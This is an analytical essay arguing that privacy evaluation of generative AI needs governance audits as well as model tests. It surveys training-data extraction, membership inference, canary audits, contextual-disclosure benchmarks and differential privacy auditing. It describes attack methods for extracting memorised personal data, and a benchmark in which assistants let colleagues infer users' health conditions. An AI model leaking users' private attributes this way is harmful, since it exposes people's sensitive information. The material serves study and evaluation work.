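# Why evaluating privacy risk in generative AI needs process and governance audits

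## The claim and the terms it uses

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Each is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that a developer has fitted to a huge collection of examples. Personal data enters these systems in several ways. The training examples, many of them from the public web, contain names, addresses and photographs. Users type medical and financial worries into chatbots. Newer systems also read a user's email, files or company databases to answer requests. Privacy evaluation means finding out whether a system exposes or misuses any of this information.

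Much of the work of evaluating privacy risk in generative AI consists of testing models. Researchers prompt a model to see whether it reproduces private text from its training data (memorisation), or try to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data (membership inference). Some researchers hold that such tests are not enough, because much of what happens to personal data happens outside the model, in a company's logs, consent settings, access rules and staff habits. They think evaluators often have to audit the organisation too.

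### Where the claim comes from

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) made the claim almost in passing in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a long guide to judging how generative AI affects people. The guide grew out of workshops with experts from companies, universities, civil society and government. They start from what they call a base system, meaning a model and components such as its training data before anyone has settled on a use for them, and divide its effects into seven categories. These include privacy and data protection, bias, financial cost and carbon emissions.

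Solaiman and colleagues list the usual tests of a model for privacy and then discuss the tests' limits. They write that systems are harder to evaluate without clear documentation, ways for people to opt out, and technical and process controls that secure user data. They therefore concluded in 2023 that robust evaluation of privacy risk will often require "full process and governance audits" that go beyond evaluating artefacts in isolation. Their 2024 revision removes the mention of audits from this conclusion: "Robust evaluations will often go beyond evaluating artifacts in isolation."

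The two wordings make different claims. A test of a whole chatbot service from the outside, without access to the company's files, would satisfy the later wording because the test covers more than the model. It would not satisfy the earlier wording, which specifies a particular instrument, so the earlier wording most needs an argument.

Both wordings share two hedges. The first is "often", which allows for exceptions. If someone runs a small model offline on a laptop, and its developer trained it only on old public-domain books, an auditor would find little that a tester had missed. The second is "beyond", since going beyond a test includes doing the test. In both versions the authors propose audits in addition to tests, so a critic who thinks they want to replace tests is attacking a stronger claim than the one they made.

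The passage is also ambiguous about whether documentation, opt-outs and controls matter because they help testers or because they matter in their own right. On the first reading, they matter because a researcher who wants to know whether a model has memorised its training data needs to see that data, which Solaiman and colleagues point out may not be accessible. On the second, they matter because an opt-out that does nothing wrongs the person who used it, regardless of how the model performs in tests. The passage supports both readings, but the second makes the claim much more interesting.

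Later work shows how easily an evaluation can omit the organisational half. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), whose team includes Solaiman, used the same seven categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* to score the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Of 186 such reports, 154 contained no privacy evaluation. The paper also describes privacy more narrowly, as the risk of memorisation or leakage of protected information, and lists inference attacks, leakage and memorisation as the things to measure. It omits retention periods and staff access because they belong to deployments, and the study covers models apart from any deployment. But a developer could still get the top privacy score without disclosing how long it keeps users' conversations.

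### Artefacts, deployed systems and controls

An artefact is a finished object, usually a model but sometimes a dataset, that an evaluator can examine apart from the people who made it. An artefact-level test is based on the artefact's outputs or its internals, such as the numerical weights set during training.

The deployed system is the model together with everything that serves it: the interface, logs, storage, memory, tools, retrieval sources, staff and outside vendors. Reuel and colleagues draw a similar line between AI models and AI systems, but their notion of a system covers infrastructure, model components and user interface, and leaves out people. People matter for privacy because an employee with a password can read a transcript that the model will never output.

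An operator can change a great deal in a deployed system without changing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the parts that can be altered: the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the filters on inputs and outputs, the retrieval sources, the tools, the memory, and the rules that determine which model receives a request. Several of these determine what personal data the model receives.

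Organisations protect data in two broad ways. A technical control is a protection that software or hardware enforces, such as encryption, an access rule or automatic deletion. A process control depends on people following a procedure, such as reviewing a vendor before sending it customer records or working through a plan after a breach. In practice, each depends on the other. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes Anthropic's retention rules as of September 2025. After 30 days, the company deleted the conversations of users who had opted out of training, but it could keep a conversation for up to two years if an automated safety classifier had flagged it. The deletion timer is a technical control, but people decide, and can change, what the classifier should flag and who may look at the flagged material.

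### Three things called privacy

People who disagree about privacy evaluation are sometimes talking about different things. At least three ideas go by the name.

Secrecy, the simplest of these terms, concerns whether anyone learns something new about a person. Most tests of memorisation are tests of secrecy, because the tester checks whether the model outputs a piece of private text.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. It defines respect for people's privacy as letting information about them flow only according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Describing a flow requires naming the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper, even if the words are identical. Solaiman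 and colleagues use the idea when they ask that nobody be able to obtain people's data from contexts where those people do not expect it to appear. Their version relies on expectations, which are a slightly weaker standard than norms because people can come to expect treatment they would be right to resent.

Lawful handling means that an organisation obeys the rules that bind it: it has a legal ground to collect the data, tells people what it will do with the data, keeps it no longer than the law allows, and acts on requests to erase it.

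A system can satisfy any one of these and fail another:

- Suppose a company must by law erase chats after 30 days, and leaves encrypted copies in a backup for five years. Nobody ever opens the backup. The chats stay secret, and the company has handled them unlawfully.
- A hospital's AI assistant tells a pharmacist about a patient's allergy so that the pharmacist can fill a prescription safely. The pharmacist has learned something private, so secrecy fails, but the information went exactly where the norms of medicine send it.
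- In 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as Mireshghallah and Li recount. Keeping them was lawful, indeed compulsory. It also broke the terms on which those users had typed, namely that they could take their words back.

What counts as evidence depends on which of these ideas an evaluator uses. Outputs can show a tester that a secret has leaked, but judging whether the leak was wrong takes some knowledge of the setting. Solaiman and colleagues themselves remark that private information may not be privacy-violating. Outputs are mostly irrelevant to whether data was handled lawfully. Evaluators do not always keep to the idea they start from. Reuel and colleagues use contextual integrity to explain why privacy matters, but nearly all the evaluation targets they then list are tests of secrecy.

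### Audits, evaluations and the three layers

"Evaluation" and "audit" overlap in meaning, and authors use them differently. Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. By these definitions, a privacy audit is one way to evaluate privacy, and may well include tests of the model.

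Computer scientists also use "audit" for something much narrower. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, distinguish a narrow conception of AI auditing, in which the auditor feeds a system different inputs and assesses the outputs, from a broad one, in which the auditor assesses how a company develops its software and manages quality. An audit in the narrow sense can be just an artefact-level test, which is why the words "process and governance" matter so much to the 2023 claim. A governance audit examines, against stated criteria, how an organisation decides, records and controls what it does with data.

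Mökander and colleagues propose auditing large language models, the models behind chatbots, on three layers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to other generative systems and specifies how much access auditors need for each layer.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Orientation | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management | Process | Facilities, documents, staff and training data |
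| Model audit | The model's capabilities and limits after initial training, before release | Performance | The model and its training data |
| Application audit | The legality and effects of a product built on the model | Performance | Ordinary use of the product, sometimes its input data |

The governance layer is process-oriented, while the other two concern performance, meaning how a model or product behaves. In the 2024 chapter, the authors say that each type of audit is necessary, but that the three give effective assurance only when coordinated. Their discussion of privacy supports this. A model audit can measure how hard it is to extract training data, but some risks of exposing sensitive information about users become visible only in a particular application.

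In one respect, the scheme falls short of what the 2023 claim requires. It prescribes governance audits for the companies that develop models, but not for the many firms that build products on top of them. Mökander and colleagues considered including those firms but decided it was impractical because they are so numerous and scattered. This limit matters for privacy because if a clinic puts a chatbot on its website, the clinic or its vendors hold the transcripts. An application audit would check whether the chatbot's purpose is lawful and how its outputs affect people, which is different from checking who at the clinic can open the transcripts. Solaiman and colleagues do not limit whose processes need an audit.

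### The argument in four premises

Since the original paper offers the claim without a worked-out defence, its readers have to supply one. The most natural reconstruction has four premises:

1. An organisation can wrong people wherever it collects, stores, uses or passes on their data, and not only where a model outputs it.
2. A test of a model reveals only what the model emits under the tester's conditions.
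3. What happens to the data elsewhere depends on documentation, consent systems and controls.
4. An evaluator can establish whether those work only by examining records, systems and practice.

In the third premise, a consent system is the set of notices, settings, records and data filters meant to carry out a person's choice.

The first premise is partly factual and partly moral. The factual part is supported by Mireshghallah and Li, who sort privacy incidents into five types by what the model does. In four of them it acts as a store of data, an agent, an engine of inference or a search engine. In the fifth, a whole chat transcript leaks through a compromised provider or a consent that the user never understood, and they record the model as "not directly involved". Harms of the kind the premise describes therefore exist. Whether to accept the moral part depends on what one means by privacy.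 Someone who cares about contextual integrity or lawful handling can accept the premise as it stands. If secrecy is all that matters, one may say that a backup kept too long wrongs nobody until somebody reads it, and accept only the weaker claim that storage creates a risk of wrong.

The second premise is not quite right as worded, because some tests examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. It can easily be reworded to cover both, since neither a model's weights nor its answers show how long a company keeps user data. The phrase about the tester's conditions matters more to the argument. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging one component in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. In their examples, the auditor may see only the best behaved of a company's many models, or the operator may change the configuration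 after the test, say by switching on a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next. The error can also exaggerate a danger, since strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low. Their argument is based on reasoning about how AI companies work, and it is mainly about safety and security, with user privacy as one part of information security. It applies reasonably well to privacy tests, but it does not establish how often such tests have misled anyone.

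AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, make the problem worse. An agent may query a database, search documents, call outside services and recall past sessions in a single task. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) covers the benchmarks for each of these and finds none that tests an agent across all of its data sources under one privacy policy. This is good evidence about the state of testing in 2026, but it does little to show a permanent limit, because somebody could build the missing benchmark.

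The third premise holds even when a model runs entirely on the user's own device and sends nothing out. There is then no retention policy to worry about, but local processing, which Mireshghallah and Li recommend where possible, is itself a technical control, and someone still has to check that nothing is sent. The premise does need qualifying, because outsiders can override an organisation's documentation, consent systems and controls. The court order against OpenAI overrode users' deletions, and a thief can get around access rules. "Depends" should therefore mean "depends largely".

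The argument depends most on the fourth premise, particularly the word "only". Outsiders can learn something about a deployed system without anybody's permission. In a service test, for example, an investigator submits a prompt and tracks where the data goes. If a supposedly private prompt reaches an advertising company, the investigator can tell that something is wrong without seeing the records. Service tests examine systems, so strictly they fall within the premise, but they weaken the inference from it to the need for an audit of the organisation.

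Such tests cannot confirm that something did not happen. An outside tester cannot tell a transcript that the company has erased from one that it keeps in a locked archive, or tell whether an employee read the transcript last March. Claims of this kind concern operating effectiveness, which means whether a control worked throughout a period rather than whether it was well designed on paper. The evidence for them is in logs, tickets, settings and the memories of staff. In a related result, Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators gave far more detail than developers on most subjects, but only developers could speak with authority about where their data came from. Still, the premise makes examination necessary but not sufficient, because records can be incomplete, or a company can tidy them for the auditor.

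### Three conclusions that people draw

One might conclude from these premises that audits should replace tests of the model, that evaluators need both, or that audits help evaluators interpret the tests.

The argument does not show that audits can replace testing a model by attacking it, because none of its premises gives a reason to think that an organisation with excellent records has a model that won't leak private data. A company may log every access, honour every opt-out and delete data on schedule, and its model may still output a stranger's telephone number that it memorised in training without anyone at the company noticing. This limit should be stated clearly because a company that would rather not have outsiders attack its model might welcome the conclusion that audits are enough.

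The 2023 wording amounts to a claim that audits of the organisation should be added to tests. If people can suffer wrongs that only an examination of the organisation would find, then an evaluation without one is incomplete. How often that gap matters is an empirical question, and the "often" in the claim is a guess.

The claim about interpretation is more modest and rests on different grounds. It would hold even for an evaluator who cared only about leaks from the model. Suppose a tester tries a thousand prompts and extracts no personal data. If the developer removed personal records before training, the result is about what one would expect. If the developer left them in, the tester may have tried the wrong prompts. If the operator serves users a different version of the model from the one tested, the tester may have learned little about the risk those users face. The tester needs information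 from the organisation to tell these cases apart. Getting it does not always require an audit. An accurate description of the training data and a reliable record of which version is live might be enough, but a full audit becomes necessary when there is reason to doubt them.

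## What tests of a model's outputs can show

The argument's second premise is that a test reveals only what a model outputs under the tester's conditions. How serious this limit is depends on how the test works. Testers can check for memorisation and membership inference, plant marked records before training and look for them afterwards, or give a model a secret along with a task and see whether it reveals the secret. The access required ranges from an ordinary user account to control of the training run. In all of these tests, finding a leak is much stronger evidence than finding none.

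### Extracting memorised text

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard extraction test. The tester takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a passage known to be in the training data and gives the model the first 50. If the model continues with the other 50 exactly, the tester counts the passage as extracted. Repeating this for thousands of passages gives an extraction rate.

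A tester can check directly whether a model reveals a specific piece of personal data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concerns models given further training on a specialised collection, such as a hospital's records. The tester gives the model the words that come immediately before a personal detail in that collection and sees whether the model supplies the detail.

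Both versions can be run through ordinary use of the model, but they require the training text, which developers often withhold or cannot fully account for. A tester without that text can have the model generate many passages and look for ones that seem memorised. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) credits this approach to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who used it to recover sensitive information. The tester still has to find a way to confirm that a suspicious passage came from the training data.

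A model may reproduce a passage exactly by guessing well, without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training had ended. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to produce only ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. When it had to produce 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones. A long match is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but interpreting a short one requires a comparison group such as the later passages.

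Memorisation of names, telephone numbers and email addresses is hard to test because they are short and the prompt may give the answer away. Someone who knows a person's name and employer can often guess the work email address, and so can a model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that such cues inflate estimates of memorisation, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) sets out a test that controls for them. A correct guess is not evidence that the model stored the address, but it can still harm the person, since whoever reads the address can write to it.

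A tester learns less from a failed extraction than from a successful one. Cooper and colleagues state that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, and one of their experiments shows why. They calculated the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigned to each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared the results with those for a later book by the same author that the model had never seen. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. Yet a tester who sampled up to 100,000 continuations of each stretch could expect to see only 12.3% of the novel word for word.

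If privacy means secrecy, text that nobody can extract in practice does not seem to be a leak. This reasoning is less convincing for lawful handling, because a person who asks a company to erase their data may care about what the model still holds as well as what it is likely to print.

Products also differ, so a clean test result for one is a poor guide to another. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from one commercial model, between 70% and 77% from two others and only 4% from a fourth, despite the providers' safeguards.

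### Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a narrower test of whether the model trained on a document the tester already has. The tester computes a score, usually based on the probability the model assigns to the document's words, and guesses that the document is a "member" of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Researchers often summarise the two rates as the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

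Most of these attacks need the probability that the model gave to each token, which many commercial services withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need these probabilities. The attack prompts the model to continue the document many times and measures how much the continuations overlap with the real text.

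Many early attacks succeeded for reasons that had little to do with the models. Researchers who could not see the training data had used documents' dates to guess which ones it contained. A popular benchmark called WikiMIA treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on those articles, without access to any model. It caught 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed for the benchmark. Old and new articles differ in subject and style, so an attack could do well just by telling old writing from new. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but used such benchmarks for part of their evidence because there are few alternatives for closed models.

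Wang and colleagues found a way to remove the difference. Developers shuffle their data before training, so a copy of the model saved partway through has been trained on a random part of the data. Wang and colleagues used that part as the members and the rest as the non-members. On the Pythia models, a family of open research models, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The highest AUC was 0.513. Word-counting classifiers did no better, as expected if the two groups were alike.

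In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on wording, and where possible on date and text quality, across nine kinds of OLMo 2 training data. They also removed non-members that shared too many phrases with the training data. The highest average AUC among 18 attacks was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of these, among the oldest and simplest tested, only adjusts the model's score for how well the text compresses. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than any other kind of data.

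They then undid the matching to see how much it mattered. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. On a collection of mathematical web pages, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A badly built benchmark can therefore make a working attack look useless or a useless attack look effective.

Even careful matching doesn't show how much of a trace training leaves in a model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, answered that question by controlling the training. They re-ran a late stage in the training of the smallest OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens. Before the run, they prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on subject area and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the data. The original run of the same stage, identical except for those insertions, showed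 what the model would have been like without them.

The main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and was added to the training data once. In 85.4% of them, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. So a single exposure leaves a trace, though that trace may not appear in any text the model generates.

It is hard to tell from the trace whether a single document was in the training data. With the original run for comparison, the attack had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of members (documents that were in the training data). At that rate, if 200 of 100,000 documents were members, the attack would flag about eight of them and about 998 non-members, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. If half of the documents were members, 79% of the flags would be right. A tester therefore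 needs to know roughly how common members are to judge how likely a flag is to be right.

Repetition makes a large difference. When a paper went into the data eight times, the attack caught 79% of members at the same false-positive rate, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Collections are also easier than single documents. With a good comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. How good the comparison model is matters a great deal:

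| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original run, identical except for the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

The best attack without a comparison model scored 0.566. Nobody has the model in the last row outside an experiment, and building the one in the middle row requires the developer's training recipe and data.

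A high score can also be misleading. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other papers. This shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. Without a matched group of non-members, a positive result may mean only that the model saw similar documents. A negative result is very weak evidence that a record was not used, since an attack with nearly ideal access missed 96 of every 100 members. Wang and colleagues note that stronger attacks exist, but these require training many comparison models, which is very expensive. A patient who wants to know whether a developer used their record would do better to ask for the developer's data records, if they exist.

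### Canaries in training data

A canary is a unique record that someone plants so that its later appearance reveals a leak. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe a full procedure they developed at Google. They had a language model write 6,000 unusual but email-like texts. They mixed a random half into the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails from a failed energy company, and held back the other half as a control group. In the main experiments, each planted text appeared ten times. They then fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the mixture.

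After training, the researchers ran two tests. In the first, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability the model gave each text, and how well that change separated planted texts from held-back ones. In the second, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and asked for the next ten. They then subtracted the number of held-back texts it completed from the number of planted texts it completed, to correct for lucky guesses.

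Canaries are useful because a positive result is easy to interpret. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), which concerns models that generate artificial patient records, points out that a model cannot infer a random canary from the rest of the data, so a model that produces one must have memorised it. It is less clear whether real people's records face the same danger. Most are less unusual than a canary and do not appear ten times, so a canary audit is probably best read as a test of something near the worst case.

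A negative result depends on the choice of canary. When Mitchell and colleagues trained models with formal privacy protection, their own canaries leaked in cases where every other design they tried gave no significant signal. An auditor using one of the other designs would have passed the same models. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for privacy. More generally, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that extraction tests and scores based on a text's probability can disagree in either direction. Standard probability-based audits missed a leak that they had planted.

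Planting canaries requires control of the training data, so an outsider cannot add them to a finished model. (Sending a canary through a live service is a different test, of how the operator handles user data.) Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the released model, because otherwise the result applies to a different model. The canary audit is therefore a borderline case between testing and auditing, since its evidence comes from the model's behaviour but it can happen only inside the developer's process.

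### Benchmarks of improper disclosure

The tests described so far concern training data, but an assistant can also leak what it learned from its user earlier. To test for this, researchers put private facts into a model's instructions or memory, give it a task that involves another person, and check whether its reply reveals facts that person should not receive. Many of these benchmarks use contextual integrity as the standard for judging what the model may share. Running them requires only the ability to query the model and write its context.

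*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests miss if they look only for facts that the assistant states outright. In its example, an assistant is arranging a hotel for a user with type 1 diabetes through a travel coordinator at the user's work. The assistant asks for a refrigerator in the room for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can easily work it out, so a colleague learns about a medical condition that the user did not choose to share. The assistant could instead have asked only whether the room had a refrigerator.

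Huang and colleagues built 950 test instances from ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. The attributes included health conditions, religions and money troubles. They scored leakage only on tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive facts. Each of five models wrote five replies per instance. A separate model played the recipient, which was given only the reply and had three guesses at the person's sensitive attributes. Because the recipient would sometimes guess correctly by chance, they repeated every test with the sensitive facts removed from the assistant's memory and subtracted the recipient's success rate in those runs.

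They also compared two prompts. The ordinary one told the assistant to personalise its reply, and the privacy-aware one added that it should not overshare. The table gives the percentage of instances in which at least one of the five replies leaked, after subtracting for inferred attributes.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy-aware prompt | Inferred, privacy-aware prompt |
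|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

Under the privacy-aware prompt, three models stated the attribute in fewer than 1% of instances, but the recipient could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2%. Allowing the recipient only one guess lowered that range to 13.0% to 21.0%. Having GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer before replying or removing the name of the condition from its memory did not help much.

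These figures may overstate the everyday risk. The simulated recipient had instructions to look for private attributes, but a real travel coordinator may never wonder why someone wants a refrigerator. Counting an instance if any of five replies leaks also gives a higher rate than counting single replies. Some of these inferences may not be violations, since some diabetic travellers would be glad of the refrigerator and wouldn't mind who knew about their diabetes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant explain the risk to the user and get approval before sending such a reply, which seems right because only the user can say which inferences are unwelcome.

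The study supports the second premise because a benchmark that looked only for stated facts would have passed three of these models, which shows that a test reveals only what its judge can recognise. But it also weakens the case for audits, because a better test of outputs found the problem without anyone having to open a company's files. Output tests may need further improvement. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that other patterns in a model's ordinary answers can reveal secrets held in its context, which a judge looking for the secret in the wording would miss.

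Adding one instruction to the prompt cut GPT-6.1-Sol's leak rate on stated facts from 10.3% to zero, and an operator can change its instructions at any time. Better tests will not remove this difficulty. A positive result shows that the model can leak in a situation like the one tested, and others can check it by rerunning the test. A negative result holds only for the scenarios, judge and instructions used in the test, so a tester who doesn't know the operator's instructions can't say whether it applies to the product.

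### How much a clean result rules out

If a tester sends a model 10,000 probes and finds no leaks, the result statistically supports a much weaker conclusion than that the model doesn't leak.

If each conversation leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* probes all find no leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues solve the same formula for *n* to work out how many attempts an extraction would take. Setting the chance of finding no leak to 5% with *n* = 10,000 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003. A higher leak rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. In general, the bound after *n* probes with no leak is close to 3/*n*.

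If the upper bound on the leak rate is 3 in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 30,000 leaks a day. It could also have none, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. To lower the bound to one leak a day, the tester would need about 300 million probes with no leaks.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every leak. If the tester's software detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 leaks a day. With GPT-6.1-Sol under the privacy-aware prompt, software that searched for stated attributes would have missed every case in which the recipient inferred an attribute.

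A more serious assumption is that the probes resemble real use. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* observes that most evaluations of memorisation use a single query or always take the model's most probable next word, which may not reflect how people use deployed models. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from a user who has connected an email account, and a tenth of those conversations leak. At 100 million conversations a day, that makes 10,000 leaks a day, but a tester with no connected account could send another million probes without finding one.

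Testers' probes can be harsher than ordinary use, because testers are trying to make the model fail. If skilled attackers spend weeks on a model and get nothing, that is more reassuring than getting nothing from 10,000 random questions. But the figure of 3 in 10,000 then applies only to the attackers' probes, not to the service, and how reassuring the result is depends on a judgement of the attackers' skill. To get a rate that applies to the service, the tester would have to draw probes from a random sample of real conversations. Only the operator has those, and letting a tester read them raises a privacy question too.

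### Differential privacy

Because clean tests prove so little, some developers look for a mathematical guarantee. The main candidate is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change what a training procedure produces. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

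Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result, so someone who sees the result can learn little about whether the record was included. The term δ allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails.

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, defined over all the models it might produce. A procedure that ignores its data and always produces model X is perfectly private. Another procedure might produce model X if Ms Jones's record is in the data and model Y if it is not. Anyone who knows this second procedure and sees the resulting model can tell whether her record was included, so the procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε. Because both procedures can produce model X, no test of a finished model can prove that its training was differentially private. Proof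 requires an analysis of the algorithm and evidence that the developer's software carried it out.

A test can, however, refute the guarantee. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attacker would say "the record was in the data". Then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*], with the record included, is the attack's true-positive rate, and Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*], without it, is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore limits every possible attack:

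true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 0.10 at a false-positive rate of 0.001. Ignoring δ, e^ε must be at least 0.10/0.001 = 100, so ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. A developer's claim that ε = 1 would therefore be false, because if ε were 1, the attack could identify at most about 0.27% of members at that false-positive rate, not 10%.

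The rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. If they come from 3,000 independent trials with the record and 3,000 without, the false-positive rate is based on only three false positives. Calculating 95% confidence limits lowers the bound on ε from 4.6 to about 3.4, which would still refute a claimed ε of 1 but not a claimed ε of 4. The method can refute a privacy guarantee but can't confirm one, because a weak attack gives a low bound, which is compatible with a good guarantee, a bad one or none.

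Trials of this kind take a lot of computation when each one requires training a model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers moved from training a model many times, thousands of times in one method, to planting many independent canaries in a single training run. The single-run approach needs a more careful statistical analysis than the simple sum above.

Attacking a trained model can expose mistakes in the training code, which a mathematical proof of privacy does not rule out. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source implementation of a training method that its developers had described as differentially private. They attacked the models it produced and found, with 99.99999999% confidence, that the implementation did not satisfy the claimed guarantee.

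*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) suggests that examining the software itself is often a better way to find such mistakes. Its method inspects the program's internal state while it runs, which takes far less computation than analysing large numbers of outputs. The method found bugs in major differential privacy libraries, which many developers rely on. An outsider can inspect a public library this way, but checking that a company used the corrected version, with the settings it advertises, requires looking at the company's own systems.

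Even when a guarantee is true, its strength depends on what counts as a difference of one record. Many guarantees compare a dataset with the same dataset minus one record. *Beyond Membership* (2025) found that attacks could measure more leakage than such a bound allows, because they compared datasets differently. A person who appears in 50 records also gets much weaker protection from a guarantee that covers one record at a time.

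Che and colleagues show that the protection against extraction also depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. Suppose e^ε is 100, as above, and again ignore δ. If an attacker had one chance in a million of guessing an identity number, the guarantee keeps the chance of extracting it from the model below 1 in 10,000. For a random four-digit PIN, the limit is 1 in 100. For a yes-or-no fact that is as likely as not, such as whether someone carries a gene, the guarantee gives almost no protection, because the limit is 99.5%.

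## Privacy failures that occur outside the model

Differential privacy protects people whose records a developer uses in training, but not someone who types a question into the finished model, because that question was never in the training data. The argument's first premise implies that an organisation can still wrong that person. Judging the premise requires knowing where else the question goes.

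### The path of a prompt

Suppose a man asks a legal chatbot whether his expired visa will stop him from renewing his lease. The web page may contain scripts (small programs) from analytics and advertising companies, which can read what is on the page. Browser extensions can often read it too. Mireshghallah and Li report that two popular extensions, ChatGPT Writer and Merlin, collect extensive user data despite privacy claims.

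When a user sends a question to a chatbot, it goes to the company behind the chatbot. Many such companies have no model of their own and pay another company to run one. Mireshghallah and Li point out that chatbot companies can choose to share their users' prompts and the answers with OpenAI, which has offered free usage in return. Users would usually have no way of knowing about this sharing.

The chatbot company may use a router, a service that accepts requests in a single format and passes each one to one of many hosts, which are companies that run models on their own computers. Sometimes a reseller sits between the customer and the host. Encryption normally protects the question as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a news article about failures at such hosts, cites the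 security company Dragos as saying that every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response.

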